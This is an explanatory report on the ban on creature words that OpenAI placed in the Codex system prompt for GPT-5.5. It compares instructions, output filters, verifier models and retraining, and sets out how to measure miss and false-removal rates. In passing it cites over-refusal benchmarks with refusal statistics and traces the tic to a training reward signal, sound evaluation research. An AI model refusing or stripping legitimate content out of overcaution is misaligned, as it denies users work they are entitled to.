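# Can a ban on creature words in a language model's output be made robust? Instructions, filters, verifier models and retraining compared

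## What was the ban on creature words, and what would make one robust?

The ban on creature words was an instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, meant to keep the language model GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures. (A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes and edits software for a user.) OpenAI added the instruction because GPT-5.5 had a verbal tic, a word or phrase that a model keeps using with little reason in context. The model used creature words, the names of animals and mythical beings, as metaphors for software bugs, kitchen appliances and much else. The ban drew wide attention in late April 2026.

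Using "goblin" or "raccoon" is legitimate when the user's request or material calls for it, as when someone writes a fantasy game, keeps a wildlife database or asks about folklore. The practical problem is how to suppress an unwanted topic without harming the answers in which it belongs, which is harder than deleting a word nobody ever needs.

Users posted many samples of the habit. Mother Jones (2026) collected several, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic". Futurism's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* reported one user's claim that Codex had written "goblin with a flashlight" about a bug fix. It also reported a chat log, posted by another user, that contained nearly a dozen goblins. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his logs and found that one of his agents had inserted the word several times in one day. The reporter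 who described this in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* guessed that the model was using it where a person might say "thingy". That seems about right, since the word adds no information about ovens. The posts come from people who noticed the habit and found it funny, so they show what it looked like but are poor evidence of how common it was.

### From GPT-5.1 to the published instruction

OpenAI first investigated the creature words in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These percentages leave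 out the starting rate, and use of a very rare word can nearly triple without most users seeing it. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

The company and its users saw a larger rise with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could then choose. Its prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT (66.7/2.5 against 33.3/97.5). The remaining third of the mentions came from responses where the user had not chosen Nerdy.

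OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. The company traced the habit to a reward signal (the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise) used in training that personality, and removed the signal. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, but it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added the instruction.

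GPT-5.5 came out in the week before the discovery (Engadget, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026). On 28 April the software developer Willison (2026) posted the line on his blog, and *Wired* and other outlets reported it the same day. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI did little to discourage the jokes, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a mock request to train GPT-6 with "extra goblins". Nik Pash, who works on Codex, denied that the line was a marketing gimmick. When Roth posted his logs, Pash replied that the behaviour was "indeed one of the reasons" for the line.

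Pash has some outside support. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reported that the operators of LMArena, a site where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one, said GPT-5.5 did use words such as "gremlin" and "troll" more often there. The site had no instruction against creatures in place. OpenAI published its own explanation on 29 April, and nearly every available figure for the episode comes from it. The counts behind those figures are not public.

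### What the line said

The model is instructed never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the mention is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query. This sentence appears twice in a set of instructions that runs to more than 3,500 words, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins, Gremlins'*. The instructions also include reminders to avoid emojis and em dashes unless the user explicitly asks for them.

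The ban has six named words, an open category and an exception with a high bar. The open category covers unlisted creatures such as badgers and krakens. The high bar makes the model more likely to leave a creature out when in doubt. The wording also doesn't quite match the habit it targets. A model that calls a bug a goblin is talking about the bug, so a very literal reader could obey "never talk about goblins" while keeping every goblin metaphor. A capable model will probably take the intended meaning, but the gap shows how much such a line relies on the model's interpretation.

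### The model and the text around it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. To write an answer, it takes all the tokens so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. How likely "goblin" is at any point therefore depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

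Developers control part of that text through the system prompt, which they put before the conversation to direct the model. Willison (2026) describes system prompts as hidden, and in most products the user never sees them. Codex is an exception because OpenAI publishes the program's files on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it calls the system prompt "base instructions".

Changing a model's weights takes further training, and the change goes wherever the model goes, whereas changing the surrounding text takes only a file edit and affects only the products that carry the new text. Codex users can change this text without changing the weights. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* lists a setting that replaces the built-in base instructions with a text file of the user's choosing. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes a command that uses this setting. The command extracts GPT-5.5's base instructions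 from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line that contains "goblins", and starts Codex with what remains. This removes the request to leave creatures alone but doesn't change the weights.

### The alternatives

People in an online forum argued over whether a written list of forbidden animals was a sensible way to fix a model. One commenter defended the list by asking the critics how they would have done it and going through the other options.

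OpenAI could remove every "raccoon" with an output filter, a fixed rule that blocks, deletes or replaces listed words, either while the model writes or afterwards. The commenter objected that a project might actually be about raccoons. The filter only matches the word, so it can't distinguish a raccoon metaphor from an entry in a wildlife database.

OpenAI could run a second model, called a verifier, to check each answer and correct it where necessary. Unlike a fixed rule, a verifier can take context into account. The commenter expected it to use twice the power, but that is a guess, and the real figure depends on how large the second model is and how much it has to read. The commenter also pointed out that somebody would still have to define in writing what is banned. This objection is stronger, because a verifier needs an instruction much like the one OpenAI wrote for Codex, with the same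 decisions about what counts as a creature and what counts as relevant.

The remaining option was to train a new model with a bias against the topic. The commenter assumed that OpenAI would do this for the next version, and objected only that it takes time. The timing of GPT-5.5 supports that objection, since OpenAI found the cause of the habit after the model's training had begun.

The main critic in the thread thought retraining was the only real repair, because a keyword ban treats the symptom. The critic expected new unwanted words to keep appearing until the list crowded out the useful part of the prompt. The critic also had a good counterexample to the exception for relevant uses. Someone who asks for a story about a princess rescuing a knight from an evil sorcerer's castle has not mentioned goblins, but goblins may still suit the story as henchmen. By the end the two agreed that the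 line was a stopgap but disagreed, without any measurements on either side, about whether that was good enough for a problem this silly.

### Four tests

In AI security, "robust" usually means able to withstand an attacker. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI describes strengthening its cyber safeguards against adaptive attacks, in which people change their approach when blocked. The safeguards on the version called Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards get in the way of harmless users, and offers those users a retry on a less capable model.

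Hardly anybody using Codex is trying to trick it into mentioning a goblin, and anyone who wants one can run OpenAI's own command. When a filter guards against attacks, blocking some innocent requests may be worth it, because a missed attack can do serious damage. A missed goblin only irritates the reader for a moment, whereas wrongly deleting one from the code of a fantasy game can break the game. A ban on creature words should therefore let some through rather than delete many legitimate uses.

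A ban on creature words is robust if, in ordinary use, it catches variants that nobody listed, allows legitimate uses, works across products and throughout long conversations, and still works in the next model version.

Unlisted variants matter because the list of tic words kept growing. The check in November covered two words. When OpenAI later searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, it also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words. A list written in November would have missed all four. Mother Jones quotes the phrase "Tragic little digital swamp creature", which plainly shows the same habit but contains none of the six names in the Codex instruction.

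A longer list of banned words would not make the ban robust, because the words also have legitimate uses. The same search turned up "frog", and most of its uses were legitimate. The Codex instruction still covers frogs, as animals, and relies on the model to allow the legitimate uses. Its exception refers to the user's query, which is narrower than the user's material. If someone asks Codex to fix a failing test in a program that tracks raccoons, the query doesn't mention an animal, but a useful answer may have to. A robust ban allows that mention, as well as the henchmen in the sorcerer's castle.

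A ban can also be present in one product and absent from another. OpenAI's line was in Codex, so it had no effect on LMArena, whose operators said they got to see GPT-5.5 "run free", Mint reported. Users of OpenClaw, a platform on which a model operates the user's computer in a persona the user selects, complained that their agents talked more and more about goblins without being told to. Long sessions also strain a ban, because the system prompt comes at the beginning and the text after it can grow very long. Willison notes that a version of Codex released at the end of April can keep looping on a goal until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. The ban has to hold late in such a session, even after a mention of a goblin has become part of the text that the model continues.

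Retiring the Nerdy personality made creature words less common in GPT-5.4, but their use rose again in GPT-5.5. Codex stores written instructions separately for each model, which is why OpenAI's goblin-freeing command has to select the GPT-5.5 entry by name. Someone must therefore decide whether to include the ban for each new model. Users also don't all get updated instructions at the same time. *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, sayan-oai's note on a change to Codex's code, explains that OpenAI had refreshed the GPT-5.6 instructions in the public code while stable copies of the program still had the older ones.

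Advice on how to write such instructions also changes between model generations. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, made the cut in its coding agent because its newer models did better with less text, and that it moved away from hard "do not do this" rules. OpenAI seems to have kept some. The Chinese technology site ITHome published an unofficial account of the Codex prompt for GPT-6 Sol, *OpenAI GPT-6 Sol 被破解，30 万字系统提示词已泄露* ("OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cracked, 300,000-character system prompt leaked"), which quotes a list of words to avoid, such as "delve", "foster" and "leverage". None of the quoted passages concerns creatures, but they are a small part of the prompt. By late November 2026, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi was already reviewing GPT-6.2, several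 versions after the model for which OpenAI wrote the ban.

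## How can one tell whether a ban works?

Testing a ban on creature words requires measuring both the miss rate, which is the share of unwanted mentions that a method lets through, and the false-removal rate, which is the share of legitimate uses that it blocks or alters. Neither rate means much alone, because a method that does nothing has a false-removal rate of zero and a method that deletes every creature word has a miss rate of zero. A third measure, precision, is the share of a method's interventions that hit an unwanted mention.

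### The measures on invented traffic

Because OpenAI's counts are not public, the traffic in this table is invented, so that every method can face the same numbers.

| Kind of answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Legitimate use of a listed creature word | 3,000 |
| Tic with a listed creature word | 2,000 |
| Tic with an unlisted creature | 1,000 |
| No creature at all | 994,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 |

Real traffic is messier. People ask about their dogs, and a single answer can contain both a legitimate goblin and a tic.

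Suppose a method changes 2,500 of these answers, 1,800 with tics and 700 with legitimate uses. It misses 1,200 of the 3,000 tics, a miss rate of 40%, and damages 700 of the 3,000 legitimate uses, a false-removal rate of 23%. Its precision is 1,800 out of 2,500, or 72%.

A count of missed tics can easily leave out unlisted creatures. If all 1,800 corrected tics contained listed words, someone who searched only for listed words would find 200 of 2,000 tics remaining and report a miss rate of 10%.

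Precision also depends on the ratio of tics to legitimate uses in the traffic. A game studio might see only 300 tics for every 3,000 legitimate uses. With the same miss rate and false-removal rate, the method would correct 180 tics and damage 700 legitimate uses, so precision would drop to about 20%. High precision on general chat is therefore a poor predictor of how the method will perform for that studio.

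A tester can count how often a filter or a verifier intervenes. An instruction or further training changes what the model writes in the first place, so there are no interventions to count. The tester has to run the same prompts with and without the ban and compare how often unwanted creature words appear. If they appear in 30 of 10,000 answers without the instruction and in 6 of 10,000 with it, the miss rate is 20%. The same comparison on prompts that call for a creature gives the false-removal rate.

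### What counts as a tic

All of these calculations assume that someone has already separated the tics from the legitimate uses. This requires context, because "goblin" can be a tic in an answer about ovens and the subject of an answer about folklore.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, argue that identifying a verbal tic takes repeated observations, either across comparable contexts or within a long conversation. One goblin in one answer is therefore not enough. Their review sorts tics into seven categories and gives each a question to ask about the context. Creature words fit at least three of the categories:

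- "Lexical preference" covers overused words such as "delve". The question is whether the word is overrepresented against writing of the same genre, and whether it expresses a distinction the text needs.
- "Rhetorical template" covers formulaic phrasing, where the question is whether the phrasing advances the argument or only adds emphasis.
- "Local repetition" covers a phrase that keeps coming back within one text or dialogue, where the question is whether the repetition helps the reader.

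The comparison with the same genre matters because programmers were using creature words long before language models. In a discussion of GPT-5.5's habit, one person pointed out that "gremlin" was a common name for mysterious faults in older technical writing, and another quoted a 1970s Unix manual in which "a gnome deep in the system is gathering your characters". In Business Insider's article *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking*, the founder of a coding tool reported that GPT-5.5 had offered to keep watching a process "rather than leave a little perf gremlin running unattended". This case is borderline because a human engineer could easily have written the same thing about a performance problem. The phrase "goblin bandwidth", from the same article, is harder to defend as ordinary technical usage.

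A comparison with human writing can show that a model has a habit, but it can't show which mentions are excess. If engineers write "gremlin" in 1 message out of 10,000 and a model does so in 30, about 29 of the 30 are excess, but the count doesn't identify which 29. Wu and colleagues therefore propose two measures. Incidence is the share of answers in which the pattern occurs, and unwarranted incidence is the share in which an annotator judges at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate. In the invented traffic, listed creature words have an incidence of 0.5% and an unwarranted incidence of 0.2%. An answer about a goblin game that also calls a bug a goblin counts as unwarranted, which seems right for measuring misses, but the legitimate mention still has to be counted separately when measuring false removals.

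The annotators need examples of appropriate use as well as examples of the tic, and Wu and colleagues want studies to report how often annotators agree and which cases they could not resolve. Reading thousands of answers is slow, so a tester will probably hand much of the work to another language model, and the choice of model can matter. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of models sorted requests by whether a cooperative answer would contain something a person could act on. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 requests, while a pair from different companies agreed on 75.9% of a different, smaller set of 399. The gap may partly reflect harder cases in the smaller set, but two models from one company could also make the same mistakes. This is a particular worry for creature words, because a model that overuses them may fail to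 flag them in other answers.

### A fair test

The best template for the test is XSTest, from safety research, which Röttger and colleagues created in 2023 to measure how often a language model refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) calls it the first test suite explicitly designed for this purpose. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to "kill a process", meaning to stop a program on a computer. A model that reacts to the word "kill" instead of the meaning of the request refuses to answer.

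XSTest measures the two kinds of error separately. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained with a fixed refusal as the target answer refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. For a creature ban, the corresponding figures would be a false-removal rate of 9.2% and a miss rate of 24%. The study used a language model to classify the answers, because a polite refusal with an explanation may contain none of the usual refusal phrases. Keyword counts can miss creatures in the same way, since a model can keep the metaphor and change the animal.

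For a creature ban, each pair of prompts should differ only in whether a creature belongs. One might be a bug report about a shop that charges customers twice, and the other a bug report about a game in which goblins drop their gold twice. Both deserve a full answer, whereas XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that the model should refuse. Any creature in the answer about the shop is almost certainly a verbal tic, and an answer about the game that avoids the word "goblin" has probably left out something relevant. Most of the labels are therefore settled in advance. The tester runs every pair with and without the ban and also scores the quality of the fix, because an answer can mention goblins where they belong and still get the code wrong.

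The test should also include less clear-cut cases, such as the program that tracks raccoons, where the animal appears in the code but not in the request, and the story about the sorcerer's castle, where goblins are optional. For the story, the tester can only check whether goblins become much rarer under the ban than they are without it, or than they are in comparable stories by people. Partial damage also needs its own score. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) separates full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. With creature words, a partial refusal would be an answer that fixes the raccoon program but calls the raccoon "the animal" throughout.

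That study also introduced two successors to XSTest. XSB has 580 prompts of twelve types, and MS-XSB tests conversations of several turns. Other researchers used language models to write much larger sets, including PHTest with 3,260 prompts and OR-Bench with 80,000. The study of door-in-the-face requests tested six models on prompts from ten public suites. The classic over-refusal suites were close to saturated, so they left little room to tell current models apart. A fixed set of goblin prompts would probably become saturated too, especially if a developer trained on it.

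The test also has to count substitutes. *Don't Say It!* (2026) examined language models playing Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using certain other words. When the researchers made the forbidden words and their relatives impossible to generate, the model had to use synonyms or roundabout descriptions. A model that can't write "goblin" may likewise write "imp" or "tiny saboteur". If all 2,000 listed tics in the invented traffic turned into imps, a count of listed words would find none, but readers would be as annoyed as before. The tester should therefore read samples of answers written with and without the ban, and compare how often they use any metaphor that turns a fault or an object into a little creature. The word list also needs translating and checking for each language, because English lists transfer poorly to Chinese, as Wu and colleagues note.

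Long conversations need their own test prompts. One GPT-5.5 user, whose settings asked for a wry sense of humour, told the model that he liked a goblin joke and then got goblins and tiny hats in every other turn. He had encouraged them, but most people who enjoy a joke once don't want it repeated throughout a conversation, so it is unclear whether the later goblins were legitimate. In a test, the user could make a goblin joke early on and then change the subject to a database, and the tester could count creature words 20 or 50 turns later. For a coding agent, the tester should count creature words separately in final answers, progress messages and code, because those in code comments last longer than those in progress messages, which soon scroll away.

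The tester should also record the exact model, date, settings and system prompt. Wu and colleagues note that in September 2026 Xiaomi replaced its MiMo model, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. Anyone who compared answers from before and after the switch could have credited the improvement to their own prompt.

### How many answers it takes

A handful of prompts is too few to show that the problem is gone, though testers who see no goblins in them often conclude that it is. If each answer independently has probability r of containing a tic, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit on r when none are seen, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n.

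| Answers with no tic | Rates above this are excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Ten clean answers do not rule out that a model produces a goblin in a quarter of its answers. An informal experiment described in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* has this limit because it used ten answers for each combination of model and prompt.

Without a ban, tics appear in 0.3% of the invented traffic, so a tester needs about 1,000 answers, all free of tics, to rule out that rate under a ban. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a ban has halved the rate to 0.15%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly 16,000 answers with the ban and 16,000 without.

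Unlisted creatures are especially hard to find. In the invented traffic, 995,000 answers contain no listed word, and 1,000 of them contain a tic. Someone who reads 1,000 of these answers at random can expect to find about one tic, and has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. Searching for a very broad list of animals and monsters and reading only the matches would take less work, but it would still miss a "tiny saboteur".

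Answers from the same conversation are not independent, because a goblin in one turn makes another more likely. Wu and colleagues therefore advise calculating uncertainty by conversation. If each conversation has either many goblins or none, 1,000 clean answers from 50 conversations of 20 turns count as only 50 observations, enough to rule out only goblin rates above about 6% of conversations.

Test results also depend on the choice of prompts. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, so that a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would still turn up about 500 times. The model mentioned goblins in 2.4 of every 100,000 answers about the meaning of "get sandbagged", and in 79 of every 100,000 answers to a request involving video game characters and Godzilla, 33 times as often.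 The researchers only searched for the word, so some of the goblins in the Godzilla answers may well be legitimate. To rule out the lower rate, a tester would need about 125,000 clean answers to the "get sandbagged" question alone. These figures don't describe GPT-5.5, but they show why 1,000 clean answers to a single prompt give little assurance about other prompts.

A ban that suppresses goblins when a tester asks for them may do little about those the model mentions unprompted. Xun and colleagues tried to elicit seven behaviours with instructions, such as telling the model to mention goblins in the first sentence. This took little effort, but the answers were a poor match for those in which the model showed the behaviour unprompted. Xun and colleagues also point out that people use a released model far more often, and in more varied ways, than its testers do, so a habit too rare to appear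 in testing can still appear after release.

### LMArena's count

LMArena, a site for comparing models that is now also called Arena, receives more prompts, and more varied ones, than a small test includes. On the day people were sharing the Codex instruction, it posted a plot of how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words on the site. According to the Business Insider article, the rise with GPT-5.5 was especially noticeable when the model was not in its high-thinking mode, in which it reasons longer before answering. Any test of a ban should therefore cover more than one reasoning setting.

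The site had no ban, so the Codex instruction cannot be the only reason the model mentions goblins in the plot. This also means the plot can only serve as the baseline in a comparison of output with and without a ban.

LMArena's count also does not separate unwarranted creature words from appropriate ones. "Troll" is an ordinary word for someone who provokes people online, and some users of the site were presumably writing fantasy stories. Once the goblins became a joke, people may have gone to the site to ask for them, which would raise the count for the newest model. The mix of users and the length of answers can also change between model releases, and longer answers are more likely to include a creature word. In its statement, LMArena gave no rates and did not say whether it had adjusted the count for any of this.

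The site could run a better comparison with data it already has. Whenever GPT-5.5 mentions a goblin there, a second model has answered the same prompt. If the second model also mentions goblins, the prompt probably called for them. Counting only the prompts where GPT-5.5 alone mentions a creature would remove most of the fantasy stories and much of the effect of people deliberately asking for goblins. Annotators would still have to check the remaining cases, and the count would be too low wherever both models have the tic.

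## Does it work to tell the model not to mention creatures?

Telling a model not to mention creatures probably prevents most unwanted mentions, but it can't prevent all of them. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-5.5 mentions goblins in Codex with and without the instruction, so the evidence comes from a small experiment by an outsider and from studies of other models and other forbidden words.

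### How an instruction suppresses a word

The line in the Codex prompt is part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. Training has made the model likely to follow instructions in that text, so the line lowers the probability of "goblin". But the probability stays above zero, and the line doesn't check which token the model picks, so the word can still reach the user.

Suppose GPT-5.5 mentioned a stray goblin in 1 of every 300 Codex answers without the instruction, and the instruction made this 20 times rarer. (Both numbers are invented.) Someone who reads 50 answers a day would see a goblin every four months instead of every six days, and would probably consider the problem solved. A million answers a day would still contain about 170 goblins, and some users would post them online.

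The exception for relevant creatures works the same way. If a project tracks raccoons, its files are also part of the input, and they make "raccoon" more likely while the ban makes it less likely. The result depends on which effect is stronger. The model can omit a relevant raccoon or mention an irrelevant goblin.

### Why OpenAI used one, and what it costs

OpenAI used an instruction because it had already trained GPT-5.5, and other companies patch their models this way too. In July 2025, people who asked xAI's Grok 4 for its surname got "MechaHitler", because the model searched the web and picked up a viral meme. xAI edited the prompt to discourage such searches. Willison notes that it later added the words "even when asked". A commentary on Claude's system prompt published by O'Reilly calls such lines hotfixes, which a company no longer needs once it has trained the next model to behave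 differently.

OpenAI hasn't explained why the sentence appears twice and did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment. One copy follows a rule about the tone of final answers and the other follows a rule against platitudes, so OpenAI may have put the sentence into separate lists for different kinds of message. It may also have repeated the sentence for emphasis.

Repeating the sentence costs little. It has 25 words, probably 35 to 40 tokens, so the two copies add 70 to 80 tokens to the input. A coding agent calls the model again for every step, such as reading a file or running a test, and each call includes the system prompt. A task with 200 calls therefore sends both copies 200 times, about 16,000 tokens in total. At $3 per million input tokens, the price of Grok 4 at its launch, that is about five cents. The real cost is probably lower, because companies often charge less when the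 opening of the input stays the same from call to call.

The two copies take up about 50 of the prompt's 3,500 or more words, so they don't crowd out much. Adding a line for every verbal tic would be more of a problem. *Prompts in the Wild*, a 2026 study of prompts that developers wrote into program code, found an average of 2.28 constraints per prompt, but the longest prompts had up to 155 separate rules.

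The line applies only in Codex. OpenAI published a command that removes it and leaves the rest of the Codex prompt in place, so anyone can run the same coding tasks with and without the ban and attribute any difference to the ban alone.

### The LessWrong experiment

The one public experiment with the Codex prompt did not make that comparison. It appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, and its writer spent about an hour trying to get goblins out of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, all at the high reasoning setting. Each model answered four prompts ten times with no system prompt, and ten times with the entire Codex system prompt. The prompts asked the model to:

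- name a creature that starts with G, in one word, and ignore its system prompt;
- give its favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n";
- say what it would want to discuss if the conversation were about fantasy and adventure;
- say in one word whether goblins are good or bad.

The table gives the number of answers out of ten, first without a system prompt and then with the Codex prompt.

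| Model | Creature: "goblin" | Favourite word: "goblin" | Fantasy: mentions goblins | Goblins are "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 7 → 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 10 → 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 → 1 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 10 |

With the ban, the number of answers that mentioned goblins fell from 18 of 150 to 4 of 150 over the first three prompts. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.2, which went from 13 to 1. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI wrote the ban for, mentioned no goblins in 30 answers without it, so the ban could not lower its count.

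None of the four prompts reproduces the verbal tic either. "Goblin" is a reasonable answer to a request for a creature starting with G or a favourite word. When GPT-5.2 stopped choosing it, the Codex prompt had if anything suppressed a legitimate use, which did no harm because other words work just as well.

Ten answers per cell can reveal only very large changes. GPT-5.4 named a goblin three times with the Codex prompt and never without it, but this is weak evidence that the ban backfired. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in five, and the table contains 20 such comparisons. GPT-5.5's change from ten "bad" to ten "good" is much stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 90,000 tries.

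The Codex prompt reversed GPT-5.5's answer on whether goblins are good, and almost certainly GPT-5.4's. Goblins are plainly relevant to that question, so this side effect would count as damage to a legitimate answer if the answer mattered. But the experiment can't show that the ban caused it, because the prompt also contains thousands of words about coding, tone and personality. A playful personality may make a model more likely to call goblins good. The prompt also changed answers that have nothing to do with creatures. When asked for its favourite word, GPT-5.5 answered "garden" nine times out of ten without the prompt and "gumption" seven times out of ten with it, and OpenAI has banned neither word.

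The writer concluded that the goblins were probably not a product of training and thought it more likely that they came from a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out. OpenAI then traced them to a reward signal. An hour of short questions had not been enough to find the habit or to test a remedy for it.

### Does naming goblins make them likelier?

Telling a language model not to mention creatures might make it more likely to mention them, because a word that has already appeared in the input often becomes more likely in the output. The Codex prompt names six creatures twice in the input of every call. People have a similar problem, which psychologists call ironic rebound. Someone told not to think of a thing will probably think of it, and the classic demonstration from 1987 used a white bear.

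Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Their 5,000 prompts each gave a topic and an instruction of the form "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word. They reported rebound, meaning the word became more likely, right after the instruction. It was strongest when the distracting text was about the same topic and weakest when the text only repeated earlier material. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little rebound or even the reverse.

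This is weaker evidence for the pink elephant problem than it seems. The main chart compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest distracting texts, both in prompts that contain the instruction. It therefore shows that the word becomes less likely as the text moves further from the mention, which would also happen if the prompt had mentioned the word without banning it. To show that a ban backfires, one has to compare it with a prompt that doesn't mention the word. The researchers defined such a comparison, but the chart doesn't use it. Some of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, were also trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so they treat "do not mention the Eiffel" mostly as text about the Eiffel Tower.

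*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compares forbidding a word with saying nothing about it, in a model that does follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana wrote or collected 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is", and asked for exactly one word. In half of the runs, the prompt also forbade the natural answer by name. Rana first measured the probability that the model gives the word when it isn't forbidden, which the paper calls semantic pressure, or P0. The model then gave 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, for 40,000 answers in all.

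| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| below 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The fitted curve is p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P0)), where p is the chance that an answer breaks the rule and P0 is the chance that the model would have used the banned word without the rule. The curve gives p = 5% when P0 is 0 and 45% when P0 is 1. Individual prompts vary widely around it.

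The ban made a large difference in prompts where the word was most likely to appear without it. Among prompts with a P0 of 80% or more, the ban lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points on average, based on Rana's averages for successes and failures, weighted by the number of each. The same calculation for prompts with a P0 below 20% shows almost no change, and if anything a tiny increase. In most of those prompts the word was already rare and became slightly rarer, but in 62 of 1,004 the ban raised its probability by an average of 41 points.

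Telling a model not to use a word can make the word more likely, which is known as the pink elephant problem. This is a problem for a ban on goblins, which most answers wouldn't mention anyway. The instruction raised the banned word's probability in about 16% of the 2,500 prompts. Rana calls this priming, and found it in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule and in 13% of those where it didn't. Most failures, though, happened because the ban had too little effect.

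Rana's set-up probably exaggerates the problem for creature words, because the model had to fill a blank with exactly one word and the ban put a candidate in the prompt. A request for Codex to fix a checkout page has no blank that a creature word could fill. Rana also tested only one small model, and had to rerun every experiment after finding errors in the paper's first version.

A closer match to the goblin case is the work of Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, because their prompts did not require the forbidden thing. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, for example, to describe an arctic environment, sometimes adding "Do not mention white bear". They used 17 concepts and 136 prompts, each in five versions:

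- With no instruction, 10.0% of answers mentioned the concept.
- With an instruction to include it, 48.3% did.
- With an instruction to avoid something unrelated, such as flowers, 12.3% did.
- With an instruction to avoid the concept, none did.
- With an instruction that only described the concept, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", none did.

Zero out of 136 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, but a drop from 10% to that is a good result for one line of text. The concept didn't disappear entirely. Answers written under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers written with no instruction, by 0.012 on a similarity measure. A model told not to mention self-harm, for example, often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The researchers also detected the concept more strongly in the model's internal activity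 than when the prompt hadn't mentioned it, though less strongly than when the prompt had asked for it. They did not find the full white bear effect, in which forbidding something makes it more prominent than asking for it.

If creature words underwent a similarly small shift in meaning, the model would stop calling a bug a gremlin but still describe it as "mischievous" and "hiding in the walls". It would obey the ban but keep the style that irritated people.

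The word game Taboo is a harder test, because the forbidden words are the ones a player most wants to use. *Don't Say It!* tested models on 194 Italian cards, telling them to avoid the forbidden words and anything derived from them. This instruction raised the share of compliant descriptions from 34.0% to 91.2% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. GPT-OSS-20B complied in 97.4% of its descriptions when it reasoned before answering and in 72.2% when it didn't. When it reasoned, all its remaining mistakes were related forms of a forbidden word rather than the word itself.

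This effect of reasoning fits LMArena's observation that GPT-5.5's use of creature words increased most noticeably outside its high-thinking mode. If reasoning helps the model apply the ban, Codex users who choose a faster setting will probably see more mentions of goblins.

These experiments all used short texts, so none tested a ban over text as long as a long Codex session. A developer could repeat the ban later in the session. Codex already does something similar for another purpose. Willison notes that its looping goal feature inserts extra instructions at the end of a turn.

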